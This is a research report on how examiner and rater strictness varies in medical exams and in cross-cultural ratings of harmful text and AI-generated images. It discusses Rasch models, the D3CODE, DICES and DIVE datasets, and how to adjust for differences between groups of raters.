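Groups of examiners also differ within a single school. In the pilot, 116 students at Keele University took a 12-station exam on four parallel circuits. Different examiners took over in the afternoon, making eight groups of examiners. The researchers filmed five students at ten of the stations, and 49 of the 67 examiners marked two films each for the stations they had examined. For a student of the same ability, the total marks from the strictest and most lenient groups differed by 5.7 percentage points, slightly more than one standard deviation of student ability. Adjusting the marks moved 6% of students across a pass mark close to the real one.

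In the pilot's estimates, group 4 was the strictest on total marks, but group 3 was the strictest on the examiners' overall ratings from 1 to 7. The pilot used only two films per station, so it is hard to tell whether the groups really used the two scales differently.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability in a Multiple-Circuit Objective Structured Clinical Examination*, with 113 new students and eight examiner groups. They filmed six students at all 12 stations and used four films per station. Of the 96 examiners, 73 marked the films. A student of average ability would have received 18.6 out of 27 from the strictest group and 20.5 from the most lenient. Adjusting scores for these differences would have changed whether one student passed if the pass mark was 16.0, and whether 18 students passed if it was 18.7.

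A later study by Yeates and McCray compared two hospital sites used by one medical school and found a 6.9% spread between examiner groups. Most of the spread was between groups at the same site, and the sites differed by only about 1%. Examiners marked fewer than half of the films they could have, so the estimates for individual groups are uncertain.

Chance could explain much of the spread within a school. Yeates and McCray estimate from the 2021 data that individual examiners' strictness has a standard deviation of 1.4 marks. If a school divided such examiners at random into eight groups of 12, the averages of the strictest and most lenient groups would typically differ by just over one mark, even if the groups had no standards of their own. Errors in measuring strictness would widen the gap, so the 1.9-mark gap in the replication isn't strong evidence that examiners in a group share a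 standard. For four schools with 12 examiners each, the same calculation gives less than one mark. The gap measured with the films was 3.44 marks, which suggests that examiners at the same school share a standard.

(The published percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. The 6.9% is a share of the maximum mark of 27, while the four-school study reports its gap as 16.3% of the 21 marks between the lowest and highest possible scores. As a share of 27, that gap is 12.7%.)

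### How many films, and which ones

Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability of students' score adjustments*, tested how much the adjustments depend on the choice of films. They deleted some of the film marks from the replication data and reran the model. The table shows how closely the new adjustments correlated with the original ones, which used four films per station and 76% of the examiners.

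| Films or examiners kept | Median correlation with the original adjustments |
|---|---|
| Three films per station | 0.93 |
| Two films | 0.85 |
| One film | 0.52 |
| 70% of examiners | 0.97 |
| 60% of examiners | 0.95 |
| 50% of examiners | 0.78 |

These correlations are inflated because the reduced sets of films are part of the full set. A better test is to compare adjustments from two films with adjustments from the other two. Those correlations were 0.41, 0.58 and 0.62, depending on how the researchers paired the films. Under the standard formula for combining two halves of a test, the middle value implies a correlation of about 0.73 between two separate sets of four films. Four films therefore give a fair indication of how to adjust students' marks, but a different four would change many of the individual adjustments.

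The test measures stability, so it doesn't show whether adjusted marks are closer to the truth. To check that, Yeates and McCray simulated exams in which they knew every student's true mark. In the simulations described below, students took 12 stations, and 80% of the examiners marked four films each. One of the two schools had more able students, but its examiners were stricter by the same amount, so the schools' raw averages would look the same.

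| Difference in strictness between schools, as a share of the scale | Average error of raw marks | Average error of adjusted marks | Students whose marks became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The error after adjustment is about 0.59 marks however much the schools differ, because adjustment removes that difference and adds noise from the film marks. When the schools don't differ, it only adds noise. With two films and half of the examiners taking part, adjustment increased the error by 22%. With eight films and every examiner taking part, it reduced the error by only 6%.

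Yeates and McCray therefore recommend first using the films to measure how much the sites differ. They would consider adjusting marks when the difference is around 10–20% of the scale, and would otherwise rely on examiner training. A developer who only wants to compare average harm in two countries doesn't need accurate scores for individual outputs, but any error in the estimated strictness gap becomes an error in that comparison.

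### Whether examiners mark films like live students

VESCA assumes that examiners are as strict with films as with live students. Examiners might miss a student's nervousness on film, or pay less attention when the student's result isn't at stake.

Yeates and colleagues checked whether examiners mark filmed performances as they mark live ones by asking examiners on the filmed circuit to mark the same students again on film. In the pilot, examiners re-marked 20 performances about two and a half hours later, and their live and film marks did not differ significantly on average. In the replication, the average difference was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.52 to 1.85. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since the interval includes differences almost as large as the gap between the strictest and most lenient groups. The examiners may also have remembered their first marks.

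If all examiners score films one mark lower than live performances, the gaps between groups stay the same and the adjustment is unharmed. The adjustment is wrong if one group changes its standard more than another, and these checks can't detect that because only examiners on the filmed circuit had seen the students live. In the four-school study, all the films came from one school, so some examiners were watching their own school's students and others strangers. A developer who took every shared output from country A would create a similar imbalance.

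How examiners watched the films seems to have made little difference to their marks. In the replication, some examiners watched them on tablets between live students, and others watched them online within three weeks. The two groups' marks did not differ significantly, although examiners were not assigned to the groups at random. Among invited examiners, the participation rate was 90% for tablets and 63% for online viewing. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* explains that the films shown between live students came in different positions for different groups, which helps to balance any effect of the student an examiner has just seen.

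An examiner who visits every school avoids the problem with films. *Sources of variation in performance on a shared OSCE station* describes four UK medical schools that used the same station. A local examiner and a centrally provided one marked each student without conferring, and their marks usually differed systematically. The central examiners act as bridge raters, so the comparison depends on them keeping the same standard at every school.

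### The Berkeley hate speech scale

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the many-facet Rasch model to harmful text. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, recruited about 10,000 people in the United States to judge 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Annotators answered up to ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insulted or dehumanised a group or called for violence. The model has the same form as for exams:

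log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

The comment's hatefulness, θ(n), replaces the student's ability, and the question's difficulty, δ(i), replaces the station's. The most difficult question was about genocide (3.11), so only very hateful comments are likely to get high answers on it. The easiest was about negative sentiment (−2.62). The resulting scale measures how hateful a comment's content is, which isn't necessarily how much harm it does to the people it reaches.

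α(j) belongs to a single annotator instead of a group. The model estimates it by comparing the annotator's answers with other people's answers to the same questions about the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues call α "severity", but a high value means that the annotator is less likely to call a comment hateful. In this report's terms, such an annotator is lenient, so anyone who reuses the published values as rater strictness has to reverse the sign.

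Each annotator judged 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each rated by four people. The other six came from a reference set of 80 comments that the researchers had chosen to illustrate levels from support for a group to calls for genocide. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each reference comment. The shared comments connected all the annotators in one network, with no two points more than six links apart.

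The estimates of annotators' strictness had a reliability of 0.94 (1 would mean no random error), compared with 0.79 for examiner groups in the VESCA pilot. Much of this precision comes from having up to 260 answers per annotator, but 0.94 is probably too high because the model treats ten answers about the same comment as separate evidence.

Kennedy and colleagues need each annotator to be consistent, but they don't require annotators to agree, because their model predicts different answers from two people when one is much stricter than the other. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, also suggest keeping the strictness estimates as information about annotators' perspectives. A classifier that receives a comment and a strictness estimate can predict how a strict or a lenient person would label the comment.

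Sachdeva and colleagues kept 8,472 of 11,143 annotators after removing those who answered too randomly or too uniformly, worked too fast or failed other checks. They also removed people with extreme values of α. This may get rid of careless work, but it could also exclude people who sincerely hold an unusual standard. In a study of several countries, a single cut-off for everyone could remove far more raters from one country than from another.

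The project shows that overlapping comments can put thousands of people on one scale, but it did not face the main difficulty of a multilingual study, that raters read different languages. Every annotator could read every comment, so the researchers could hand out batches at random and make sure each one ranged from mild to very hateful.

The raters were also all in the United States, which the researchers checked by IP address. The comments were in English, and the list of protected groups came from American hate-crime law. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a Rasch scale doesn't depend on the particular raters who helped build it. That holds for raters who fit the model, and the project did not test whether people in other countries would. For example, a comment comparing a group to cockroaches may seem more threatening in Rwanda, where radio stations used the word for Tutsis before the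 genocide. If Rwandan raters gave it a higher score for that reason, the difference would count as strictness or poor fit, because the model has only one level of hatefulness for each comment.

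## The same content rated in many countries

Unlike the Berkeley team, other researchers have shown the same harmful content to people in many countries. This crossed design rules out worse material as the reason for a country's higher average, but the content may still do more harm there, or raters there may judge it more harshly or use the scale differently.

### Uniform shifts and changed orders

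Crossed ratings contain more information than the gap between two averages. An analyst can split country c's average score for item i into three parts:

average score(c, i) = h(i) + s(c) + d(c, i)

Here h(i) is the item's average across all the countries, and s(c) is how much higher or lower country c scores items in general. The remainder, d(c, i), is specific to one country and one item, such as an unusually strong objection to a particular insult.

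The table gives invented scores for two shared outputs on the 0-to-4 scale, with two possible patterns for country B.

| | Insult to a religion | Advert for drugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Country B, uniform shift | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Country B, changed order | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

In both patterns, country B's average rating is 0.6 above country A's, as it was for the shared outputs in the chatbot example. In the uniform shift, raters in the two countries agree on how much worse the advert is. Rater strictness would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if country B's raters sincerely believe that everything is more harmful.

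A shift can't explain the changed order, because adding the same number to all of country A's scores wouldn't reverse the two outputs. Stretched thresholds can't explain it either, because raters who use the same thresholds for both outputs never put the more harmful one in the lower category. Something about the outputs must differ between the countries, such as the damage they do, how people judge that damage, or how a translator worded them. Noise and rounding can swap two nearly tied outputs, so only large reversals are good evidence of such a difference.

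When the order changes, country B also has no single level of strictness. Its raters are 1.8 stricter than country A's on the insult and 0.6 more lenient on the advert. If the shared content had included two such insults for every advert, the measured strictness gap would have been 1.0 instead of 0.6.

### Levels of offence in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4), and each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. The researchers picked half of the comments for being ambiguous. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

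Using only English let raters in different countries judge the same comments without translation, but it limited the study to people who read English well. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). One would expect the opposite if language were the main obstacle. Some people reading in a second language may have guessed instead of saying they didn't understand.

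Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that regions' average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in the Arab region, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. Country averages varied more, from below 0.6 in China to above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower scores, but this trend was significant only when the researchers left out China.

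Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Where someone lives is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a comment. Country matters more when comparing country averages, because averaging over 500 raters shrinks the individual differences by a factor of about 22 but does not shrink the differences between countries.

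Davani and colleagues tested whether ratings differed between regions because raters in different regions meant different things by "extremely offensive". They gave half of the raters a definition and let the other half use their own. The definition reduced the differences between regions only modestly. The F statistic, which compares those differences with the noise, fell from 18.95 to 15.22. But the definition described only the top category, so it may have done little to align raters' lower thresholds.

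The raters also filled in a questionnaire about moral values. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, the wish to protect others from harm, rated comments 0.14 higher. Davani and colleagues see this as evidence that moral values shape judgements of offence. Response style could also contribute, because people who readily choose high numbers on a questionnaire may do the same when rating comments. When the researchers grouped people by their moral answers, one group agreed most with all six sets of values, and most of its members came from the Indian, African and Arab regions. They may hold all six sets of values strongly, but a general habit of agreeing would produce the same answers.

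Two other crossed studies found that rating levels differed between countries. In DICES, a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, raters in India called more of the conversations unsafe than raters in the United States did. Coefficients published by Saakyan and colleagues imply that when experts considered a conversation benign, a typical rater would still call it unsafe about 11% of the time in the United States and 27% in India. *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, 2023) surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries and found that Americans perceived less harm from online harassment than people in any other country surveyed.

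These higher scores may be partly justified. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*, a summary of the same survey, reports that people with little trust in others or in the safety of their neighbourhood perceived more harm. Online threats may well be more dangerous in unsafe places. If so, anchor equivalence fails, and part of the gap in scores reflects a real difference in harm.

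### The order of 66 harms in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, studied the order in which people rank harms. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, in each country's main language. The survey covered 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to child exploitation, and described each as a post the person might see. Each person judged 33 of these, chosen at random, so about 100 people per country judged each kind.

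For every post, people entered the fine they would impose on whoever posted it and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any sum in their own currency. The researchers capped the highest 5% of the answers and then rescaled each person's answers:

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest)

Someone who sets fines of 0, 100 and 1,000 dollars gets the same scores as someone who sets fines of 0, 10 and 100. The rescaling removes differences between currencies and any habit of naming large sums. It also removes the effect of a sincere belief that all of the content is very harmful, so the results can't show which country is stricter overall. It still leaves a useful comparison, unlike standardising in a nested design, because each person's 33 posts came from the same list in every country.

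Jiang and colleagues averaged the rescaled fines and removal costs and ranked the 66 harms separately for each country. The rankings had a lot in common, with correlations between countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Clickbait ranked last or second to last in every country. But for 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart. The gap was 43 places for selling marijuana and 45 for posts that sexualise minors.

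Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The measure compares the two most extreme of eight countries, and each has only about 100 answers per harm. Many harms also had similar scores. In the United States, each place in the ranking corresponded to a difference in score of only about 3%, so a small error could move a harm several places.

Medians for whole topics are more reliable because each covers several harms. The table shows the median ranks of two topics in five of the countries, where 1 is the most harmful and 66 the least.

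| Median rank | Egypt | Vietnam | Indonesia | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 21.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 32 | 39.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs and firearms | 48.5 | 23 | 25 | 42 | 46.5 |

Egyptians ranked sexual content 27 places above regulated goods, while Vietnamese respondents ranked it about 20 places below. If a developer used these topics as anchor items, Egyptian raters would probably look stricter than Vietnamese raters when most items were sexual content, and more lenient when most were drug adverts.

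The reversal doesn't prove that Egyptians and Vietnamese have different values. A question about fines may lead people to think of local law, and Vietnam and Indonesia punish drug dealing severely. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some posts. Jiang and colleagues avoid guessing at the reasons because careless explanations could reinforce stereotypes about countries. They also point out that their categories came from the rules of American platforms, which may not cover harms that matter elsewhere.

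The survey gives little support for replacing countries with larger groups. Jiang and colleagues sorted the eight countries into five clusters, but the clusters were only weakly separated. For example, Vietnam and Indonesia shared a cluster and the Philippines and the United States did not, yet the Philippine and American rankings were more closely correlated (0.84) than the Vietnamese and Indonesian ones (0.81).

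### Adding cultural zone to a model of raters and items

The eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed include D3CODE, DICES and the eight-country survey. For ratings on a scale with several steps, their model with cultural zone is

score(r, i) = β₀ + β(zone of r) + u(r) + v(i) + e(r, i)

Here β₀ is the overall average, β(zone of r) is one number for each zone, u(r) is the rater effect, v(i) is the item effect, and e(r, i) is what remains. In a likelihood ratio test, the zone term improved the fit by more than chance would in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where 97% of raters belonged to one zone, and CREHate, where people from five countries judged English posts for hatefulness. When the model already included age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, zone still improved the fit in six datasets, now including CREHate. It no longer did in DIVE,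 a set of AI-generated images, so zone and demographics seem to overlap there.

If zone explains part of the difference between raters, adding the zone term should reduce the variance of u(r). The variance fell by about 5% on average, or by 3.2% excluding CulturalFrames, a nested dataset whose 18% drop is unreliable.

As with the country percentages, a small drop in variance can occur alongside a sizeable gap between averages. In D3CODE, adding zone reduced rater variance by only 5.2%. But raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 higher than raters in English-speaking countries, and raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 lower. These were the highest and lowest zones, and the gap between them was 0.49, not far from the 0.6 in the chatbot example.

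The more serious limitation is that the zone term adds the same amount to every item a rater judges, so it can represent only a uniform shift. The item effect v(i) is the same for all zones, and any special objection to a particular item ends up in e(r, i). A significant zone effect therefore shows that people in different zones score at different levels, but not whether they disagree about which items are worse. People who held identical views but used the scale differently could produce the same effect.

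One number per zone can be too simple, even as an estimate of strictness. In D3CODE, Saakyan and colleagues also let the effects of age and gender vary by zone, which improved the fit. For raters aged 18 to 30, they estimated that men in the Confucian zone scored 0.16 above men in English-speaking countries, although a gap that small could be chance, while women scored 0.38 below their counterparts. The measured difference between two countries could therefore depend on how many men and women each panel contains.

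### Items that only one cultural group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also examined individual items, which could reveal differences in how countries rank them. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they put more weight on survival (economic and physical security) or on self-expression (tolerance and participation). They looked for items that one quadrant would consider unsafe and the other three safe. Roughly 10% of items qualified, which they take as the share that a safety team could misclassify as safe without adequate cultural representation.

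Suppose k of the n raters from a quadrant call an item unsafe. The calculation begins with all possible shares of unsafe votes equally likely and updates on these votes. The probability that a majority of the quadrant would call the item unsafe is then

H = P(θ > 0.5), where θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

With three raters, H is 0.94 if all three say unsafe, 0.69 if two do, 0.31 if one does and 0.06 if none does. The score for quadrant q multiplies its own H by the probability that each other quadrant considers the item safe:

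S(q) = H(q) × (1 − H) for every other quadrant

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S(q) is above 0.5. The calculation includes only quadrants where at least three raters rated the item. If two quadrants have three raters each, two unsafe votes in one and none in the other are enough to pass the threshold, because S(q) is then 0.69 × 0.94, or about 0.64.

This rule can flag many items by chance. Suppose half of the people in both quadrants would call an output unsafe, so there is no cultural difference. With three raters from each quadrant, the rule would still flag the output 22% of the time. With ten from each, it would do so 28% of the time, because larger panels still often fall on opposite sides of an even split. If only a fifth of people everywhere objected, the rule would flag the output about 1% of the time with ten raters from each quadrant. False alarms therefore come mainly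 from borderline items, and D3CODE contains many of them by design.

Raising the threshold for S from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average rate from 10.5% to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 cuts the rate to 0.4%. But stricter thresholds also discard real differences. When two quadrants have three raters each, S can't exceed 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes them even if they disagree completely.

The rule also depends on where "unsafe" begins. For most ratings on a scale, Saakyan and colleagues counted anything above 0 as unsafe, to avoid missing harmful items. This makes the result sensitive to the lowest threshold. With the shifted thresholds from the earlier example (0.5 in country A and −0.1 in country B for the step from 0 to 1), an output at 0.2 would get a 0 in country A and a 1 in country B. Under the rule, it would count as unsafe only in country B, even though the two countries' thresholds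 differ only by a uniform shift.

The usual cutoff didn't work with the eight-country survey. Saakyan and colleagues used the survey's question about how upsetting each post would be, and every quadrant found all 66 kinds of content at least a little upsetting, so no item could be unsafe to only one quadrant. When they raised the cutoff to "very upsetting", 2 of the 66 were unsafe to only one quadrant. The rate is therefore 0% or 3%, depending on the cutoff. Neither figure reflects the large reversals in the countries' rankings, because two countries can disagree about which of two harms is worse while rating both unsafe.

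The published tables allow a rough check for uniform shifts. If such shifts were the main cause, most flagged items should be rated unsafe only by the quadrant whose scores are highest overall.

| Dataset | Highest-scoring quadrant | Unsafe only to that quadrant | All flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Traditional, survival | 289 | 485 |
| DICES | Traditional, survival | 107 | 130 |
| CREHate | Secular, survival | 92 | 174 |

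That quadrant supplies more than half of the flagged items in all three datasets, and the same is true of DIVE. Much of the 10% could therefore reflect general strictness. The pattern isn't conclusive, because some quadrants had enough raters for only a minority of the items and so had fewer chances to differ from the rest.

Shifts in strictness can't easily explain the exceptions. In D3CODE, 126 comments were rated unsafe only by the secular, self-expression quadrant, whose raters generally gave scores 0.27 lower than those in the traditional, survival quadrant. Some of these may be chance results on borderline comments, but others probably reflect groups ranking the comments differently. Real disagreement seems likely for a CREHate post praising Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it harmful, compared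 with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant.

Saakyan and colleagues also trained language models to tell culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from comments that every quadrant considered safe. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, while labelling every comment sensitive would have scored 0.67. Borderline comments may look more offensive than safe ones, so the model could have gained this small advantage without recognising cultural disagreement. A harder test would be to tell the sensitive comments from those that divide people within every quadrant.

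Even if every flagged item were genuine, a safety team that left out one quadrant could miss fewer than 10% of items, depending on the quadrant. In D3CODE, a team without traditional, survival raters would miss the 289 comments that only those raters found unsafe, or 6.5% of the valid items. A team without secular, survival raters would miss 12, or 0.3%.

Whether a uniform shift in ratings should count as a blind spot depends on whether raters judge the content differently or only report their judgements differently. Acting on a difference in reporting would make a chatbot more cautious without protecting anyone. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that calls something unsafe could lead to needless refusals or censorship.

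## Harm ratings of generated images: groups that use the scale differently

DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, is detailed enough to help separate differences in judgement from differences in reporting. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which uses 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. The main analysis covers 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), so each group supplied roughly one rating per pair.

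DIVE also has expert labels from the contest, where five raters trained in safety policy marked each pair as safe, unsafe or unsure. Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which these experts disagreed with one another or with the contestant who had submitted the image as harmful, so the images are more debatable than a random sample. For 366 of the pairs, only the contestant had called the image unsafe.

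All 30 groups rated nearly the same images, so the design is crossed at the level of groups. But all the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and were fluent in English, so the results describe ethnic groups within two countries and can't show how people in Asia or Latin America would rate the images. The group labels are also broad: "East Asian" included people of Middle Eastern origin, and "South Asian" included Southeast Asians. *Going PLACES* (2026) extends this kind of work to the Global South, using images that participants identified as harmful. An automatic filter classified 55.5% of those images as safe, although it checked only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content.

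### Harm to oneself and harm to others

DIVE raters answered two questions about each image: how harmful they found it themselves, and how harmful other people would find it.

| Average score | White | Latinx | East Asian | South Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the rater | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Harm to others | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

Black raters scored 0.43 higher than White raters on the first question but only 0.20 higher on the second. A general habit of choosing higher numbers would have raised both answers by similar amounts, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 0.43.

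The second question may not work as a built-in anchor, because the form didn't say who the "other people" were. Wang, Díaz and colleagues point out in *Just a Strange Pic* that groups may have imagined different people, or made different assumptions about how sensitive those people are. If all the raters had the same people in mind and the same beliefs about them, the 0.20 would be a difference in reporting, and the remaining 0.23 would be a difference in how harmful the raters themselves found the images.

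Wang and colleagues also tested whether images of raters' own groups caused the pattern. White raters had a larger gap between their two answers than other raters did, and removing the 200 pairs about race or nationality barely changed this difference. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related pairs also barely changed the difference between men and women.

Most of the disagreement was between individuals. Agreement was 0.24 across all raters and between 0.23 and 0.27 within each ethnic group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In Saakyan and colleagues' reanalysis, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 9% of the variation between DIVE raters.

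Averages also don't show how people spread their scores. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, report that some groups used the ends of the scale more, while others used the middle more. Black raters used scores of 3 and 4 the most and White raters used them the least.

### Two measures of how scores follow a reference

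Mishra and colleagues developed two measures to study these differences. Both compare a rater's scores, S, with a yes-or-no reference, U, which is 1 if an image counts as a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The calculations use two proportions:

Precision(s) = P(U = 1 | S = s), the share of images with score s that are violations

Recall(s) = P(S = s | U = 1), the share of violations that received score s

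The first measure, monotonic precision area, is high when each higher score means a higher chance of a violation. For each score, the analyst compares its precision with the highest precision reached at the scores below it:

Y(s) = sum, for i from 0 to s − 1, of [Precision(s) − max(Precision(0), …, Precision(i))]

On a scale from 0 to 4, the measure is

[Y(1) + Y(2) + Y(3) + Y(4)] / 6

The largest possible sum is 6, so the measure can't exceed 1. If the sum is negative, the measure is set to 0. The calculation skips scores the rater never used.

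The second measure, weighted recall area, is high when a rater's scores separate violations from the other images:

sum, over all scores s, of P(S < s | U = 0) × Recall(s)

This is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation. A tie counts as a failure.

Suppose a rater scores 20 images and uses each score four times. The table gives the number of violations at each score according to two invented references.

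| Score | Images | Violations according to experts | Violations according to the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With the experts as the reference, the precisions are 0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 1, which gives

Y(1) = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

Y(2) = (0.75 − 0) + (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.25

Y(3) = (0.5 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.75) = 0.5

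Y(4) = (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.75) + (1 − 0.75) = 2.25

These add up to 4.25, so the first measure is 4.25 / 6 = 0.71. The last term of Y(3) is negative because images scored 3 were violations less often than images scored 2.

For the second measure, the experts count 10 violations and 10 non-violations. The non-violations received scores of 0 (four images), 1 (three), 2 (one) and 3 (two). The result is

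(0.4 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.4) = 0.81

The same calculations give 0.13 and 0.53 when the crowd is the reference. The rater's scores haven't changed, but they look good when judged against the experts and poor when judged against the crowd.

Neither measure detects a uniform difference in strictness. If one rater uses only scores from 0 to 3 and another scores every image one point higher, each measure gives the same result for both raters. The measures would therefore miss the 0.6 strictness gap in the chatbot example.

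Response style can also affect the first measure. A rater who gives every violation a 4 and everything else a 0 agrees completely with the reference and gets a perfect score of 1 on the second measure. But only Y(4) is above zero, so the first measure is 1/6, or 0.17. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend checking for unused scores when the first measure is low.

### Results against experts and against the crowd

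Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to the 30 groups in DIVE. With the expert labels as the reference, the East Asian and Latinx groups were consistently lowest on the first measure but did about as well as the others on the second. Their scores separated violations from other images, but differences between scores matched the expert labels less closely. Among East Asian raters as a whole, for example, the share of images that experts considered unsafe didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3.

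Mishra and colleagues then took the reference from the crowd raters outside the group they were testing. They counted an image as a violation if its score reached a cutoff, and averaged the results over cutoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Black groups were now lowest on both measures.

Whether a group is "miscalibrated" therefore depends on the reference. A developer who dropped the raters who scored lowest on the first measure would mainly remove East Asian and Latinx raters under one reference and Black raters under the other.

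Neither reference is neutral. The experts followed guidelines written by people, and nobody recorded the experts' demographics, so the effects of their training can't be separated from those of their backgrounds. The crowd reference favours the views of most of the other groups. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate set of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, groups of people who considered religion important did worse on the first measure.

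Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may reflect the experiences of historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. They also cite the results for images of bias, where the Latinx and Black groups followed the expert labels most closely. But on an average of the two measures, Black raters scored 0.296 and White raters 0.294, a difference well within the 0.01 margin of error.

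The table shows the first measure by type of image, with the experts as the reference.

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters had clearly the lowest result for sexual content but the second highest for violence. If they were only using the scale in an unusual way, their results would probably be low for every type of image. Their low result for sexual content suggests that they disagree with the experts about which sexual images are harmful.

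A group can get a low result even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Each of the 30 groups contains about 21 people who mostly rated different images. If one person's 2 means the same as another's 3, combining their scores will make the steps of the scale harder to tell apart. This may matter most for East Asian raters, who agreed with one another slightly less than the members of any other ethnic group did.

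### What the scores hide

Wang and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments that DIVE raters left to explain their scores. Raters commented on only 17% of their ratings, and a third of the raters never commented, so the comments are better evidence of the kinds of reasons people had than of how common each reason was.

Some raters treated technical faults as harm. One described a distorted face as "indicative of pain", while another wrote that a different image was harmless and the man just had a slightly distorted face. Others judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. They wrote that a prompt was racist but the picture was fine, or the reverse. Two people who gave the same picture a 3 and a 0 might therefore differ only in what they thought they were supposed to rate.

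*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* identifies the same kind of mistake in ratings of the DICES chatbot conversations. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot's reply was safe and the task was to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions might prevent such mistakes.

Other comments reveal differences that instructions can't settle. Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, and many of those mentions were about images they had marked as not harmful. One rater may consider a picture harmful because it is frightening, while another is equally frightened and gives it a 0. Raters also seemed to weigh harms differently when an image contained more than one. Nudity often took priority over stereotypes, so a single score can't show whether the rater noticed the stereotype.

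The most striking disagreement was about an image generated from a prompt that used the n-word. All the Black raters marked it as safe, and all the other raters marked it as unsafe. This is only one image, and Black raters gave only about six of the 32 ratings for a typical pair, but a split this complete is unlikely to be chance. It also reverses the overall pattern, in which Black raters gave higher harm scores. Correcting for general strictness would therefore lower their scores and widen the disagreement about this image.

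### Whether to put all raters on one scale

Mishra and colleagues argue against forcing everyone onto a common scale. They criticise item response models, including V-Dem's. Such a model gives each image the same harm level for everyone, so it treats sincere disagreement about which of two images is worse as error.

For the image from the n-word prompt, the harm level would mostly reflect the other four ethnic groups, who supplied about four-fifths of the ratings. The Black raters' answers would look like mistakes, even though the word targets Black people. If they disagreed like this often, the model would treat them as unreliable and give their scores less weight for every other image. The resulting harm levels would look objective, even though the group whose view differed most had the least influence on them.

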